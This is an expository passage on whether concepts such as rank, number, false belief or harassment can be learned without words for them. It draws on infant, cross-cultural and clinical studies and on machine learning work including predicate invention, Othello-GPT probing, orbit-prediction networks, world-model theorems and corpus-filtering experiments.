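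The wider claim has better support. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pools 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, from studies of several kinds of helpful, comforting and fair behaviour. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports that current pooled estimates show a robust preference for kind characters even when they include the failed replications. Hamlin was also an author of the original paper, but the researchers registered their plans for the new experiments in advance. They showed 24 infants a puppet bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. Afterwards the infants looked at the helpful rabbit for 10.1 seconds on average and at the other for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

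This preference was fragile. In a second experiment with 48 infants, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. In one analysis the infants looked somewhat longer at the more helpful rabbit, but its 54 per cent share of their looking time was not reliably above half. They also did not look reliably longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference.

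An infant might also tell harm from help without preferring either. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* describes an experiment in which infants who had grown bored with an actor's behaviour paid attention again when the actor switched from helping to hindering, or vice versa. This suggests that infants notice the difference, although the rabbit experiment shows that they don't always notice it.

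Even a strong result would leave open what the infants had noticed. A character pushed down a hill doesn't get what it wants, which is different from being worse off than it would otherwise have been. Someone who snatches a glass of poison from a thirsty man frustrates him without harming him. A child with a concept of harm should treat that case differently from the theft of a ball. The puppet shows don't include such a case, so at most they are evidence that infants have a concept of thwarting someone's aims.

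### Anger without a word for it

Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, has no separate words for anger and disgust. In *Categorical perception of emotional facial expressions does not require lexical categories* (2011), Disa Sauter, Olivier Le Guen and Daniel Haun studied whether Yucatec speakers still see angry and disgusted faces as different kinds of face. They first asked German and Yucatec speakers to name the expressions in photographs. Only the German speakers used different words for the two emotions.

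The researchers then blended an angry face into a disgusted one in equal steps. They showed participants one of the blends, took it away, and asked them to pick it out from a pair. People who see two categories find this easier when the two faces lie on opposite sides of the category boundary than when they lie on the same side, even though the faces differ by the same amount. Yucatec speakers showed this effect as strongly as German speakers did.

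The result shows that people can perceive a boundary between facial expressions without having a word for each, but not how much they understand about the emotions expressed. Someone could see that a wrinkled nose looks different from a lowered brow without knowing that rotten food causes disgust and insults cause anger.

Kristen Lindquist, Maria Gendron, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Bradford Dickerson reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Emotion perception, but not affect perception, is impaired with semantic memory loss* (2014). They asked three people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean, to sort photographs of faces into piles by what the people in them were feeling. Healthy adults tend to make separate piles for anger, fear, disgust and sadness. The patients separated pleasant, unpleasant and neutral faces but put the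 unpleasant emotions together, although the task didn't require any emotion words.

Three patients is a very small sample, and semantic dementia takes away knowledge as well as vocabulary. Someone with the disease may forget what a corkscrew is for as well as what it is called. The patients may have failed because they no longer knew enough about anger, whether or not they had the word. The Yucatec speakers had lost no such knowledge. The tasks also differed. Matching a face to one seen a moment ago requires only good perception, but sorting photographs requires deciding which similarities matter, and a word might help with that.

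The psychiatrist and anthropologist Robert Levy described a similar gap in an entire community. After 26 months of research on Tahiti and a neighbouring island, he wrote in *Tahitians* (1973) that people there had no words for sorrow or guilt. Those who had suffered a loss said they felt sick or strange. Levy called an emotion hypocognized when people in a culture have few ways to think or talk about it. Other writers have since used "hypocognition" for any lack of concepts that comes from a lack of words.

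Levy's observations are weak evidence for that broader idea. He judged from the circumstances that people were sad and noted that they didn't call it sadness. But a man who says he feels ill after his wife leaves him may know exactly why he feels that way. Levy didn't have a test of whether such a man could recognise the same condition in a neighbour, predict what would bring it on or distinguish it from a fever. Without one, his interviews show how people described their feelings but don't establish which feelings they could tell apart. The words might also be missing because something else in Tahitian life discouraged people from dwelling on grief.

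None of this research tests resentment, which depends on what a person believes and can last long after the face has returned to normal.

### Keeping track of numbers and beliefs

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson showed this in *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008) by asking Pirahã speakers to describe a group of objects as it grew or shrank. When the group grew, speakers used a word that seemed to mean "one" for a single object, but when it shrank, some used the same word for as many as six.

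The researchers then laid out a row of objects and asked the Pirahã to lay out the same number of something else. They did so accurately, even for large groups, when they could pair the objects off in front of them. They made mistakes when the researchers hid the first row or dropped the objects one by one into a can. People without number words therefore seemed to understand what an exact match is but could not keep an exact quantity in mind once it was out of sight. On this view, number words are a tool for memory. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later questioned whether the Pirahã understood exact matches. When they tested Pirahã in another village, people made mistakes with more than three objects even when both rows were visible. Everett and Madora suggested that the earlier participants may have had some teaching about number.

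In Nicaragua, deaf children who met in new schools in the late 1970s began to create a sign language, which later pupils learned from them and enriched. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested both generations in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009). They used picture stories in which a character acts on a mistaken belief, for example by looking for an object where he left it after someone has moved it. Participants chose the picture that completed the story, so they needed very little language to answer.

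The older signers, who were adults, used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they generally failed the false-belief test despite decades of ordinary social life. Younger signers had more of these signs and did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers began to use more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved. The groups were small. People who learn new signs also have new conversations, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the vocabulary from what people learned from those conversations.

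Researchers also disagree about which part of language helps. According to *Meaning as mentalization*, some emphasise words such as "think" and "believe", while others emphasise the grammar that puts one sentence inside another, as in "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the cupboard". If the grammar is what helps, a person might need a language to reason about beliefs, but not a word for each kind of belief.

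Understanding resentment depends on the same ability. To understand why a woman resents her brother for a theft he didn't commit, an observer has to see that she believes he did it. If the Nicaraguan findings are right, someone without any language for beliefs would find this hard, whether or not they had a word for resentment.

### Harassment before it had a name

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses people who had a full language but lacked one important term. In the early 1970s, Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly groped her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She began taking the stairs to avoid him. She developed pains in her back and neck, asked for a transfer, and resigned when she didn't get one. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to state on a form why she had left. She said her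 reasons were personal, and the authorities turned her down.

Fricker takes the case from a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller and uses it to illustrate what she calls hermeneutical injustice. This happens when a group has had little influence on its society's shared ways of understanding, and the resulting gap leaves people in that group unable to make sense of an important part of their experience. The professor also lacked the concept, but its absence suited him.

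Rebecca Mason objected in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that a group can understand its own experiences well even if more powerful people don't. On that reading, Wood's main problem may have been that others didn't understand her, rather than that she lacked a concept. Her behaviour partly fits this. She knew that what the professor was doing was wrong, could predict when he might do it again, and changed her route to prevent it. But she could have done all that by understanding only this one man's behaviour.

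The wider concept seems to have formed when Wood told her story to a group of women at Cornell and they found that every one of them had a similar story. They planned a public meeting and needed a name to put on the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" before someone suggested "harassment". They rejected the earlier names because they wanted one that covered a whole range of behaviour, from the subtle to the blatant, so they must already have had some idea of what the name had to cover.

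The women still relied on ordinary language to compare their experiences, so their case doesn't show that a mind without words could have formed the concept. Baboons and infants form expectations about who will yield to whom without words, and Yucatec speakers can tell two facial expressions apart without having separate names for them. Language seems to matter more when people must track something they can't see, such as an exact quantity or another person's mistaken belief. A name for the particular concept can come later, and Wood would have used one mainly to give an official a reason he could recognise.

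## How can data that never name a concept teach it?

Baboons respond to a reversal of rank although no call they hear means "rank". A learner can form something like a concept from such evidence by positing a latent variable, a quantity that it never observes directly but that explains or predicts what it does observe. For example, a doctor who has never heard of measles might notice that fever, a cough and a certain rash tend to occur together, and suppose that patients with these symptoms share a hidden condition. She can then expect the rash when she sees the fever, even if nobody has named the disease.

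*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives a general reason to posit such variables. The true state of an agent's surroundings is usually hidden, so the agent can't behave competently on raw observations alone.

A learner that predicts well can also describe its data briefly. If it assigns an event probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to record that event. The result of a fair coin toss takes one bit, and an event assigned a probability of 90 per cent takes about 0.15. Training a language model lowers the average number of bits needed to record each next token. Learning any hidden regularity that makes the text more predictable can therefore lower that average, whether or not the text contains a word for the regularity.

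### Ranking eight animals

Suppose a naturalist watches eight animals and notes which one yields in each pair. Eight animals form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and each pair has two possible outcomes, so a plain table takes 28 bits.

The naturalist might instead suppose that the animals have a rank order and that the lower one always yields. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so it takes log₂(8!), or about 15.3 bits, to pick one out. Some pairs may break the order, so the description must also give the number of exceptions and identify them. The number can be anything from 0 to 28, which costs log₂ 29, or about 4.9 bits. Identifying k exceptional pairs costs log₂ C(28, k), where C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 28. The full cost is

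L(k) = log₂(8!) + log₂ 29 + log₂ C(28, k).

| Description | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Table of 28 pairs | 28.0 |
| Ranking, no exceptions | 20.2 |
| Ranking, one exception | 25.0 |
| Ranking, two exceptions | 28.7 |

These figures assume that the naturalist and the reader have already agreed on the animals' names and the order of the pairs. They also assume that all rankings are equally likely in advance, as are all numbers of exceptions. A code designed for rare exceptions would use fewer bits for a perfect ranking and more for one with many exceptions. If the message also had to state whether it used a table or a ranking, it would be one bit longer in either case.

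With one observation per pair, two exceptions are enough to make the ranking a worse description than the table. When the animals meet repeatedly, the ranking can be the shorter description despite many more exceptions. Suppose each pair meets ten times, and the usual loser wins in 20 of the 280 encounters. The naturalist could list the usual winner of each pair in 28 bits, then give the number of reversals in log₂ 281 (8.1 bits) and their places in log₂ C(280, 20) (100.5 bits). The total is about 137 bits, compared with 280 for recording every encounter separately. If a ranking correctly gives the usual winner of every pair, it replaces the 28 bits with 15.3, and the total falls to about 124. The reversals take the same number of bits in both descriptions, so the saving comes entirely from deriving the 28 usual winners from a single order.

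The saving depends on the animals having such an order. There are about 268 million ways to fill in the table, and only one in 6,658 of them fits a strict ranking. If the animals settled each pair's relationship by something like a coin toss, a ranking would almost never fit. Where an order does exist, knowing it saves more as the group grows. Twenty animals form 190 pairs, but their order can be specified in only about 61 bits.

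The ranking also predicts encounters that the naturalist has never seen. If she has watched the seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking, she can work out the other 21. Other sets of seven pairs are less useful. If she has only seen one animal defeat each of the rest, she knows which animal is on top but nothing about the order below it. A table of pair habits, by contrast, gives no prediction for a pair that is missing from it. Each of the Chicken-playing agents could have managed with such a table, with a separate entry for every opponent.

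The naturalist has learned rank, but not yet domination. The same 15.3 bits could describe the order in which polite guests let one another through a door. The table doesn't record what a winner could do to an animal that refused to yield, or what would happen if the winner lost its allies. It is even less informative about harm, because it doesn't record how well any animal fares. A ranking captures which observations go together, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also requires a useful model of the world to predict how things change under intervention.

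### Programs that add their own symbols

In inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, a program searches for logical rules that fit a set of facts and examples. Researchers call it predicate invention when the program adds a symbol for a property or relation that nobody gave it. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) uses the standard example. The program receives facts about who is whose mother and father, together with examples of grandparents. With only the relations *mother* and *father*, it needs four rules:

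- If A is C's mother and C is B's mother, A is B's grandparent.
- If A is C's mother and C is B's father, A is B's grandparent.
- If A is C's father and C is B's mother, A is B's grandparent.
- If A is C's father and C is B's father, A is B's grandparent.

If the program can add a symbol, which it calls *inv*, three rules are enough:

- If A is C's *inv* and C is B's *inv*, A is B's grandparent.
- If A is B's mother, A is B's *inv*.
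- If A is B's father, A is B's *inv*.

A human reader sees at once that *inv* means "parent", but the program has no such word. The symbol gets its meaning only from its place in the rules. With *inv*, the rules mention a relation 7 times instead of 12. The difference grows if the program must also learn *great-grandparent* from *grandparent*, which takes two more rules without *inv* and only one more with it.

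By the standard of Beth's theorem, *parent* adds nothing to the old vocabulary, because it can be defined as "mother or father". But the program can now use the combination as a single unit. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) compares predicate invention to great changes in science, such as Galileo's invention of acceleration. The comparison fits in one respect, because acceleration can be defined from position and time, yet physics is hard to do without it.

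Programs took a long time to do this well. According to *Turning 30* (2020), researchers have been interested in predicate invention since a 1988 paper by Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine, but early attempts failed and the popular systems left it out. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) names three of those systems, FOIL, Progol and Aleph. It also reports that meta-interpretive learning, a later method from Muggleton's group, invented a relation equivalent to *parent* while learning *grandparent*.

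A system in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) found the same solution from eight facts about mothers and fathers and seven examples of grandparents. It learns by gradual numerical adjustment, as neural networks do. The task included an extra relation, *pred1*, with no assigned meaning, and the system settled on rules that made it mean "parent". This resembles Carey's account of number words, in which a child has a word before knowing what it means. But *pred1* is a placeholder inside the program and isn't part of any language people speak.

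A learner can also master the task without forming the new concept. *ANDRE* (2026) describes a rule learner that could build its rules only from *father* and *mother*. It found the four-rule definition, which classifies grandparents just as well. To form *parent*, a learner needs room for a new symbol and some pressure to use it.

In all these cases, somebody had already named the target, *grandparent*, and supplied examples of it. *Turning 30* describes a method that needs no target. One set of rules translates the data into invented predicates, and a second set must reconstruct the original data from them. The predicates are a compressed description of the data, much as the ranking is for the eight animals. They also improved performance on later tasks, although nobody had chosen them for those tasks.

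### A game board learned from the names of moves

Any latent variable in a neural network must be a pattern in its internal activity, because the network has no list of rules to which it can add a symbol. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for such patterns in a small language model they trained on the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so the move that placed it is not enough to tell whose it is now.

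The network, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. Its only input is the list of squares played so far. No token stands for black, white or capture, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

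To check whether the network had memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and tested it on games that did. Only 0.02 per cent of its predictions were illegal moves. The test sequences were all new to the network, though some of the boards may not have been, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

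Next, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. A linear probe, which can only add up the activity with fixed weights, was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. A more flexible probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The same type of probe was wrong 26.2 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so training had made far more information about the board available.

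To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed it. They adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and then let the network finish its prediction. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it.

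The method worked just as well on boards that can't arise in legal play, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned what to do on such boards by associating them with particular games. Its record of the board therefore appears to meet Yetman's conditions for a representation, including that it keep working when circumstances change.

The linear probe had failed because the researchers trained it to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, whereas a linear probe for black and white reached only 75 per cent. The players alternate, so the pattern that means "mine" goes with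 black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe can't switch its labels every turn.

Once they had the right categories, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a single pattern to the activity, as in steering. Adding the "mine" or "yours" pattern to change who owned a disc reduced the average errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" pattern to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a pattern marking which discs had just changed sides. Removing it from a captured disc changed the predicted moves roughly as one would expect if the capture had not happened.

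The network therefore used a different grouping from the one researchers had in mind, although the two are closely related. The mismatch was easy to discover because the rules of Othello are well known. Finding the right categories might be much harder for a network's record of social life, where its concept could differ from the human one in less obvious ways.

Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The moves contain no noise and fully determine the board, and every square except the four in the centre has its own token. The network had to discover ownership and the lines that connect squares, but its designers had already divided most of the board into units, whereas nobody provides a comparable list of the relationships in a family.

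Later work has complicated the Othello result, but has also shown that it isn't peculiar to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models of different designs. The models learned similar features of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that didn't rely on labelled boards.

Nanda and colleagues found, however, that the board does not fully explain the network's moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. The network still responds to edits to the board at this stage, with an average of 0.112 errors, so it probably combines the board with simpler methods.

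In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that has learned Othello relies on the board when it learns a new task. They randomly assigned each board a label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small number of labelled games, and looked at how it labelled the rest. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

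A network of the same general design as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had not improved either score. The network tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The researchers also trained networks of another design, called Mamba, to output the whole board. These networks often produced boards with some wrong squares but the correct set of legal moves.

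This pattern makes sense for a learner that only has to predict. If two boards allow the same moves now, telling them apart doesn't improve the current prediction. The difference may matter a few moves later, but this kind of network rereads the whole list of moves at each step and can work out what it needs then. The interventions by Li and colleagues remain good evidence that Othello-GPT uses a record of the board in the game it learned. Vafa's results make it doubtful that such a record can be used for other purposes, as a concept of the board could be.

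### Predicting orbits without finding force

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on a problem with a famous history. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the path of each planet as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained those paths by a force between the sun and the planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Force is a latent variable in this account, because astronomers can see where planets are but not the force acting on them.

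The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). If predicting well were enough for a network to learn Newton's variable, this one should have learned it.

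To test whether the network already tracked force, Vafa and colleagues briefly trained it further to predict the force on a planet. A learner that already tracked force should need only a few examples. The network's predictions were poor, even for the planets of our own solar system. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different meaningless formula in each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

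Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb that work for particular tasks. A compact law would have described the data better, as the ranking did for the eight animals. But ordinary training rewards accurate predictions without directly rewarding short explanations, and a network with millions of weights has room for a long one.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network started with no information about which bins were neighbours, and it never fully learned this. A linear fit from its token patterns to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that can't represent distance accurately has little chance of learning a force that depends on it.

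Liu and colleagues therefore supplied positions as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. With these changes it predicted simulated orbits well, but a network that could use 100 past positions learned a description more like Kepler's, based on the shape of the ellipse, than Newton's, based on force. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity with an R² of about 0.998, and force with only about 0.9.

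Force emerged clearly when the researchers let the network see only the last two positions. The R² for force rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Newton's laws explain why such a short view should have this effect. Over a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t),

where r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends its path towards the sun. Two positions are enough for this calculation. They are too few to fix the shape of an ellipse around a known focus, which takes three.

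Networks learned different latent variables from the same kind of data, depending on how much of the past they could use. The Keplerian version made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. Someone choosing by predictive accuracy alone would have picked it over the Newtonian version. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the underlying mechanism could handle situations very unlike its training data.

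The result from Liu and colleagues is also limited because every simulated sun had the same mass, so the pull on a planet of a given mass depended only on its position. The network could succeed without representing mass, whereas computing the force in Vafa's experiment required it. Liu and colleagues also found force by probing for it, and they acknowledge that probing works only when researchers already know what they are looking for.

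A network that learns from stories could end up in a similar position. Titles, ages and who speaks first may predict very well who gives way in most novels. A network that relied on these cues would need no variable for domination. Its failure to learn the concept would show only in a story where the cues mislead, such as one where a servant has compromising letters and his master has to obey him.

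### Must a capable agent model its world?

The experiments leave open whether some latent structure is unavoidable once a system becomes capable enough. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves only that a certain type of ideal controller always responds to a given state in the same way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition.

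Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, it reaches state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′|s, a). They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the true state at every step and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. It also assumes that there are at least two actions, the probabilities never change, and every state can eventually lead to every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

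Under these conditions, anyone who can watch the agent pursue different goals can work out the probabilities with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability. Suppose P is 0.3 and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate. If it can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. With 1,001 steps it is at most 0.02.

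The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an agent often meets a rival at a water hole, and the rival has some chance of leaving each time the agent approaches. The agent's goal is to win a bet about its next 100 approaches. Its first action commits it to betting either that the rival will leave at most k times or that it will leave more than k times. When k is 0, a competent agent chooses "more than k", and when k is 100, it chooses "at most k". If it switches at around k = 30, the chance that the rival leaves must be about 0.3. An observer who repeats this for every state and action can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's choices alone.

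An agent needs a world model in this sense to carry out longer plans, but not to pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can make the best choice for every goal about the very next state without its choices containing any information about the exact probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

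But a low average error can hide large errors about particular events. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent lacks the assumed competence, its behaviour may fit several different environments equally well. An observer then can't tell which of them the agent has learned about. For example, a servant who has always obeyed may handle every ordinary task perfectly without his behaviour depending on what would happen if he refused. The theorem applies to the consequences of refusing only if he is also competent at goals that involve refusing.

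Richens and colleagues show that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, but they caution that this doesn't mean the agent uses a model to plan or knows anything about its world. Their proof also covers only agents that can observe their whole environment. They say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if part of its environment were hidden. Rank and resentment fall under this unresolved case because they can't be observed directly.

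*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments with hidden states. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals offering only two alternative sequences are enough. Oddly, as he points out, his result for hidden states applies even to an agent for which all states look identical. Such an agent can do as well as possible on the bets by choosing the right side at the start and then moving at random, and it may achieve its goal without any sign that it has done so.

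This happens because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true states, including those the agent can't see. The agent can choose the right side of a bet about a hidden state only if its choices already reflect the relevant probability. If the goals concerned only what it can observe, the agent could be optimal without any information about the hidden states. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the hidden world such an agent would have to learn.

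*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must infer their circumstances from their own history, so any information they have about the hidden part of the world must be in their memory. This is closer to the position of a baboon or a language model. The paper also mentions Richens and Tom Everitt's 2024 theorem that an agent must have learned an approximate model of what causes what if it copes well with a wide range of changes to its environment. Doing well under changing conditions is therefore a better reason to expect a model of causes than predicting accurately in one unchanging setting.

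The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes start from a fixed list of possible states, and the agent must encode how likely one listed state is to follow another. The two households in the discussion of Beth's theorem differ only in whether refusal brings punishment. If the list had a single entry for both, even a perfectly competent agent could satisfy the theorems without distinguishing them, because none of its goals would depend on the difference.

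## What happens when the words are taken out of the training text?

The most direct way to find out whether a network needs certain text to learn a concept is to remove that text and train a new network without it. In this method, called corpus filtering, researchers train one network on all the text and an otherwise identical one on only the passages that lack some feature. If both do equally well on a test of the concept, the second network didn't need the missing text. If the second does worse, the first may have learned something from the missing text, or the second may just have had less text to learn from. Careful experimenters check for this second possibility by training a third network after removing the same number of passages from the full text at random.

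The conclusions researchers can draw from the comparison depend on how much the filter removes. A filter for resentment could delete only the word and its close relatives, as in the library of novels imagined earlier. It could delete the whole topic, including novels and advice columns that deal with resentment, but a law report might still mention two brothers who stopped speaking after the reading of a will. Or it could try to delete anything that would help a reader work out, even indirectly, what resentment is, which might include most writing about families. Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen date, which leaves out concepts that people formed later.

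### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng and colleagues filtered mathematics out of a language model's training text to see whether the model could discover zero. In OpenWebText, a large collection of English web text, they spelled out numbers below one million, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent", then removed texts that still contained symbols such as + or =. About 45 per cent of the documents remained. They used these to train a model with 124 million weights, the same size and design as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same amount of unfiltered text and gave a third no text.

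The researchers then trained all three models on 10,000 arithmetic problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of these problems involved adding or subtracting zero or had zero as its answer. The researchers kept problems with zeros, such as 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and 3 − 3 = 0, for the test. None of the models generalised to them. After 50,000 training steps, the models' accuracy on new problems without zeros had levelled off, while their accuracy on problems with zeros showed no sign of improving.

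When the researchers mixed only 64 problems containing zero into the training set, the accuracy of the model first trained on filtered text rose sharply, to more than 60 per cent of the test problems. With 1,024 such problems, it exceeded 90 per cent. This model needed on average 48.5 per cent fewer examples than the model with no earlier training on text to reach the same accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 41.2 to 55.9).

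Zeng and colleagues repeated the first test with each of the other digits missing in turn. Digits in the middle of the range were the easiest to generalise to, and zero and nine were the hardest. In base 8, which has no digits above seven, the hardest were zero and seven. The researchers suggest that a model can place an unfamiliar digit between familiar ones but struggles to add one at either end of the range. In support of this, they found that middle digits had internal patterns closely resembling those of more of the other digits than end digits did. Since nine is not usually considered a difficult concept, zero may have been hard mainly because it comes at the end of the range.

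Some traces of zero also remained in the training material. The filter kept number words, so "zero" and "nothing" may well have stayed in the text. It also kept dates in common formats, many of which contain a 0. The arithmetic problems included answers such as 10 and 20, so the models were trained to write 0 in the ones place. Their position was rather like that of the Babylonians, who used a symbol to distinguish 3,601 from 61 but did not treat zero as a number.

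The benefit of prior training on text is also hard to interpret, because the comparison model had none. The benefit might come from the word "zero", from other talk about quantities, or from general practice at handling sequences. Zeng and colleagues ask whether their model carried an idea like "nothing" over to arithmetic, but they leave that for later work.

The model trained on unfiltered text also failed without examples, though it had presumably read about zero. So did two larger models, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, whose training text included ordinary mathematics. The researchers gave these two models new symbols for the digits so that they couldn't rely on what they had learned about the old ones. If a model that has read about zero under its usual name can't use a new symbol for it, the test partly measures the ability to attach symbols to ideas, and failing it doesn't show that a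 model lacks the idea of zero.

### Pictures without captions

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues studied this problem of attachment using pictures in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026). They joined an image classifier to a language model through an adapter, a small set of weights that converts the classifier's activity into a form the language model can use. The adapter learns from captioned images, and the researchers left out those of a few everyday things, including pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. The classifier could already classify all of these things, and the language model already had the words for them.

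The joined systems usually failed to name what was missing from the captioned images. The largest, with seven billion weights, included the right word in its answers for 21.5 per cent of the test images, compared with 87.3 per cent for a system trained on all the captions. For a smaller system that also described images, the figures were 1.2 and 84 per cent.

But these figures measure naming, and a system can fail to name something for different reasons. The large system described one pizza as a "large, round pie with a crust", which counted as a failure although it captures much of what a pizza is. It also mistook an umbrella for a colourful kite, which looks like a real confusion. A test that accepts only the usual word would score both answers the same.

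### Grammar from indirect evidence

Programs can recognise many grammatical constructions by their form, so researchers can filter these constructions out of training text more reliably than they could filter out an idea. In linguistics, direct evidence for a construction consists of sentences that contain it, and indirect evidence consists of other sentences from which a learner could infer how it works.

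*Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) includes a study by Jumelet, Abhinav Patil and others. They filtered 15 constructions out of English Wikipedia, one at a time, and trained new models on what was left. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Removing the direct evidence generally had only modest effects, which suggests that the models had learned a good deal from indirect evidence. Some of the filters were narrow, however. The passive filter removed only passives that used words from the test, so many others stayed in the training text.

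In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained language models on text that contained no phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unexpectedly goes with a plural. The models still learned the pattern, with help from related constructions.

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) got a different result when they added invented nouns to the training text. A sentence like "wug loves herself" shows directly that "wug" goes with "herself". "Wug helping the child loves herself" shows this indirectly, because the reader has to work out that the wug, not the child, loves herself. The models learned from the direct sentences but failed to generalise from the indirect ones.

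*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) repeated the filtering on up to 5.6 billion tokens, whereas earlier studies had used around 100 million words or fewer. One of its four constructions involves words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". On the largest corpus, removing sentences with correct uses of these words lowered accuracy on the construction from 86 per cent to 54, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy on two of the other three constructions fell to chance or below.

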